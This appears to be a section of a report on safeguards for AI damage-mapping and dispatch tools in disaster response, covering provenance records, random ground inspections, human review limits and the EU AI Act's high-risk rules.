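A provenance record shows what happened to a piece of information before it appeared on screen. The record for a house at Dekle Beach might show that the house was photographed on 28 September 2024, the image was reduced to 25 cm per pixel, the outline was not corrected, and no person checked the label. An officer who read that would have good reason not to send a crew based on the label alone.

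Provenance can also show that many reports have one origin. If 50 news sites repeat the same post about a collapsed bridge, a tool that counts mentions will count 50 reports unless an analyst traces them to that post. SAPEA lists traceable provenance among the qualities crisis data should have. Software can record most of it automatically, but staff who retype figures have to add the source by hand, which takes perhaps ten seconds per entry. There is little evidence that recording provenance improves decisions, since the municipal pilot that logged every recommendation measured only trust.

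Each entry needs to record both when somebody observed the fact and when the report arrived. A report that arrives at noon may describe a road as it was at six in the morning. The display can then mark some kinds of entry as old sooner than others. An entry for an open road might turn grey after three hours, for instance, while one for a collapsed building would stay on the map. The right limits depend on the hazard, since floodwater can close a road much faster than a drought can.

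Damage maps need a separate colour from the start for places that nobody has observed. Cloud covered part of Black River after Hurricane Melissa, and if the map had shown every building as either damaged or undamaged, 59% of the labels would have had no image to support them. Software that has already identified the cloud can colour these buildings grey almost instantly, and a coordinator can use the grey areas to decide where to send the next flight.

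### Inspecting a sample of buildings

None of these safeguards can detect a flooded ground floor under an intact roof. Inspectors have to find that damage in person, but they don't need to visit every building.

Take the earlier example of an area with 10,000 buildings, of which a model flags 875 as badly damaged. The agency picks 100 of the flagged buildings at random, and inspectors find that 46 are truly damaged. The best estimate is therefore that 46% of all the flagged buildings are damaged. For a share *p* found in a sample of *n* buildings, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

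1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For a share of 46% found in 100 visits, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) = 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. The true share is probably between 36% and 56%, or 315 to 490 of the 875 buildings. Halving the margin would take four times as many visits.

If each visit takes 15 minutes including travel, five teams can finish 100 visits in five hours. That is too slow for choosing the first rescue site but fast enough for ordering shelter kits on the second day. Based on the result, crews using the map can also expect to find damage at about half the addresses.

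The agency also has to inspect a sample of unflagged buildings, because the 46% figure doesn't measure how much damage the model missed. Suppose the model correctly flags about 400 damaged buildings in each of two counties but misses 100 in the first and 1,000 in the second. Inspectors who visit only flagged buildings could find 46% of them damaged in both counties, although the first has about 500 damaged buildings and the second about 1,400.

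A random sample of 100 unflagged buildings would distinguish these cases fairly well. In the second county, inspectors would find about 11 damaged buildings and know that the map had failed. In the first, they would find about one, with a one-in-three chance of finding none. Finding none wouldn't prove that the model missed none. As a rule of thumb, if inspectors find no damage in *n* visits, the true share of damaged buildings could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 visits, that is 3%, or about 270 missed buildings.

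Inspectors can sample more buildings where hidden damage is likely, such as beside the river, as long as they weight the results to correct for the extra sampling. The sample must otherwise be random. Teams that choose the 100 buildings nearest to open roads may miss the hillside where a landslide did the most harm. If they can't reach that hillside, their estimate applies only to the places they could reach.

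### A challenger and a time to reconsider

In the epidemic exercise in The Hague, participants noticed that their files differed, but nobody had the job of merging them. An emergency operations centre could assign one person on each shift to challenge the data before a major decision, and let that person delay the decision by ten minutes. That person would ask where the figures came from and which places had sent none. An agency with a single employee might have to phone someone in a neighbouring county to fill this role.

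The exercise suggests such a role could help, but didn't test one. A challenger who objects to everything would be no more useful than the officer who rejects labels at random.

Setting a time to reconsider is easier because it needs no extra person. Under a search plan, crews could first check 20 randomly chosen addresses that the map flags as damaged, then stop to count how many actually are. If the map's flags are right 46% of the time, the crews should find about nine damaged buildings. They would find three or fewer only about once in 260 times. The agency could agree beforehand to go back to searching street by street if the count is that low.

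SAPEA recommends setting the rules for action before a crisis and keeping them the same whether a forecast comes from AI or an expert. It cites the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted scientists over reassurances given before the earthquake, and a higher court later acquitted them. Officials can more easily explain a decision that turned out badly if it followed a rule agreed in advance. But the rule may not fit the actual disaster, so the plan also has to name someone who can override the rule.

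There is little research on how well these last safeguards work. Tiggeloven and colleagues reviewed 324 papers on AI in early warning, and about 1% concerned preparedness to respond. Only about 21% of the 158 study locations had a prototype or a working system.

### What a reviewer can catch

At many agencies, the main safeguard is a person who reviews the model's output before release. A reviewer with the same image as the model can catch mistakes visible in it, such as a shadow labelled as debris or a building outline that covers a lawn. The reviewer can't tell from the image that there is water damage under a roof or that a road closed an hour after the photograph was taken. Catching those errors requires separate information, such as a phone call to someone at the scene.

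Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 labels wrong, and only ten of those errors are visible in the image. A reviewer who corrects seven of the ten leaves 13 wrong labels. If the reviewer also mistakenly changes 5% of the 80 correct labels, that adds four errors, for a total of 17. These numbers are invented, but single reviewers who checked satellite labels for CLARKE's developers also missed many errors, judged by the later committee's standard.

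Volume makes this worse. Two reviewers with an hour each have 7,200 seconds between them.

| Labels to review | Time for each label |
|---|---|
| 100 | 72 seconds |
| 875 | 8 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.7 seconds |

At 0.7 seconds per label, the reviewers are approving the map without examining it. They would do better to spend the hour on the labels that determine where crews go and a random sample of the rest, and mark everything else as unreviewed. If two people looked at only part of the map, the display should not describe all of it as "checked by a person."

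SAPEA accepts that people who approve each decision keep real control only if they can understand and question the AI's advice. It found no evidence yet on how much human control is adequate for different uses of AI in crises. It reports that developers of crisis tools don't consistently build in human review or test it under stress.

### The EU's rules for dispatch systems

The European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical services, or decide which call gets help first. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples to show which systems count as high-risk.

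| Tool | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Software that picks out life-threatening calls in a queue, while a call-taker makes the decision | High-risk |
| A wildfire model that clearly recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Software that transcribes calls and identifies keywords, without judging urgency | Outside this category |
| A flood or wildfire forecast with no link to dispatch | Outside this category |
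| Weather analysis that helps a commander position firefighters before a probable fire | Covered but exempt, because it is preparatory |
| A display that combines casualty locations and sensor readings without ranking the casualties | Covered but exempt, because it only organises facts |

A provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer. It also can't avoid it by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the European Commission would assess parts that together influence a decision as one system. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and describes its examples as not exhaustive. No final version seems to have followed.

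The draft's examples for emergency services don't include a building damage map. By the draft's reasoning, the category probably covers software that turns such a map into a list of rescue sites, but not a map that only gives a general picture. An outdated road list or a casualty marked in the wrong place can mislead a commander even if the display ranks nothing, yet the draft exempts such displays on the assumption that they present "existing and factual information".

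SAPEA's review, which came out before the Commission's draft, is inconsistent about which tools are high-risk. It notes that the Act doesn't list general early warning or situational awareness tools as high-risk unless they affect dispatch. But in its example of AI used for warnings and damage assessment in the 2021 German floods, it assumes that the high-risk rules would apply. The draft supports the narrower reading.

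None of the high-risk requirements applies to dispatch systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments entered into force |
| 2 December 2027 | The requirements begin to apply to high-risk dispatch systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and public authorities must have brought systems intended for public authorities into line, including older ones |

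A system on the market before December 2027 does not have to comply until 2030 unless its design changes significantly. A city could therefore run an old dispatch system for more than three years from now without meeting the new requirements.

The EU AI Act's main data requirements cover the data sets that developers use to train, validate and test a system. If a system doesn't learn from data, they cover only the test data. Even with a well-trained system, a dispatcher could send an ambulance down a closed road if the system's road reports are out of date. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to make sure the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. That duty doesn't extend to data an ambulance service doesn't control, such as a phone company's location data or another agency's road reports.

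The July amendments also relaxed the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency could therefore comply even if its reviewer has never seen the model fail.

### Guidance from aid agencies

Aid agencies have issued their own guidance, although much of it concerns privacy. SAPEA describes a data protection handbook from the International Committee of the Red Cross and guidelines from OCHA's data centre on who may see data and when to delete them. These rules protect people from misuse of their data, which matters a great deal when a list shows where displaced families are sleeping, but they are less useful to an officer checking whether the list is accurate.

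Deleting data promptly can also make errors harder to investigate. If an agency deletes the photographs after a response, nobody can later find out why the model classified a house as undamaged. The agency can reduce this problem by keeping the image's date and resolution, the model version and the inspector's finding, without the residents' names.

SAPEA suggests going further, with shared European tests for crisis AI and audits after each deployment. It says many current tools, including satellite damage models and report-writing assistants, don't yet fully meet the Act's standards for high-risk systems, although its table of shortcomings has no numbers. Agencies that buy tools outside the high-risk category can still write some of those standards into their contracts. For example, a county could require a vendor to reject images below an agreed quality and pay for 100 ground inspections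 after the first storm.
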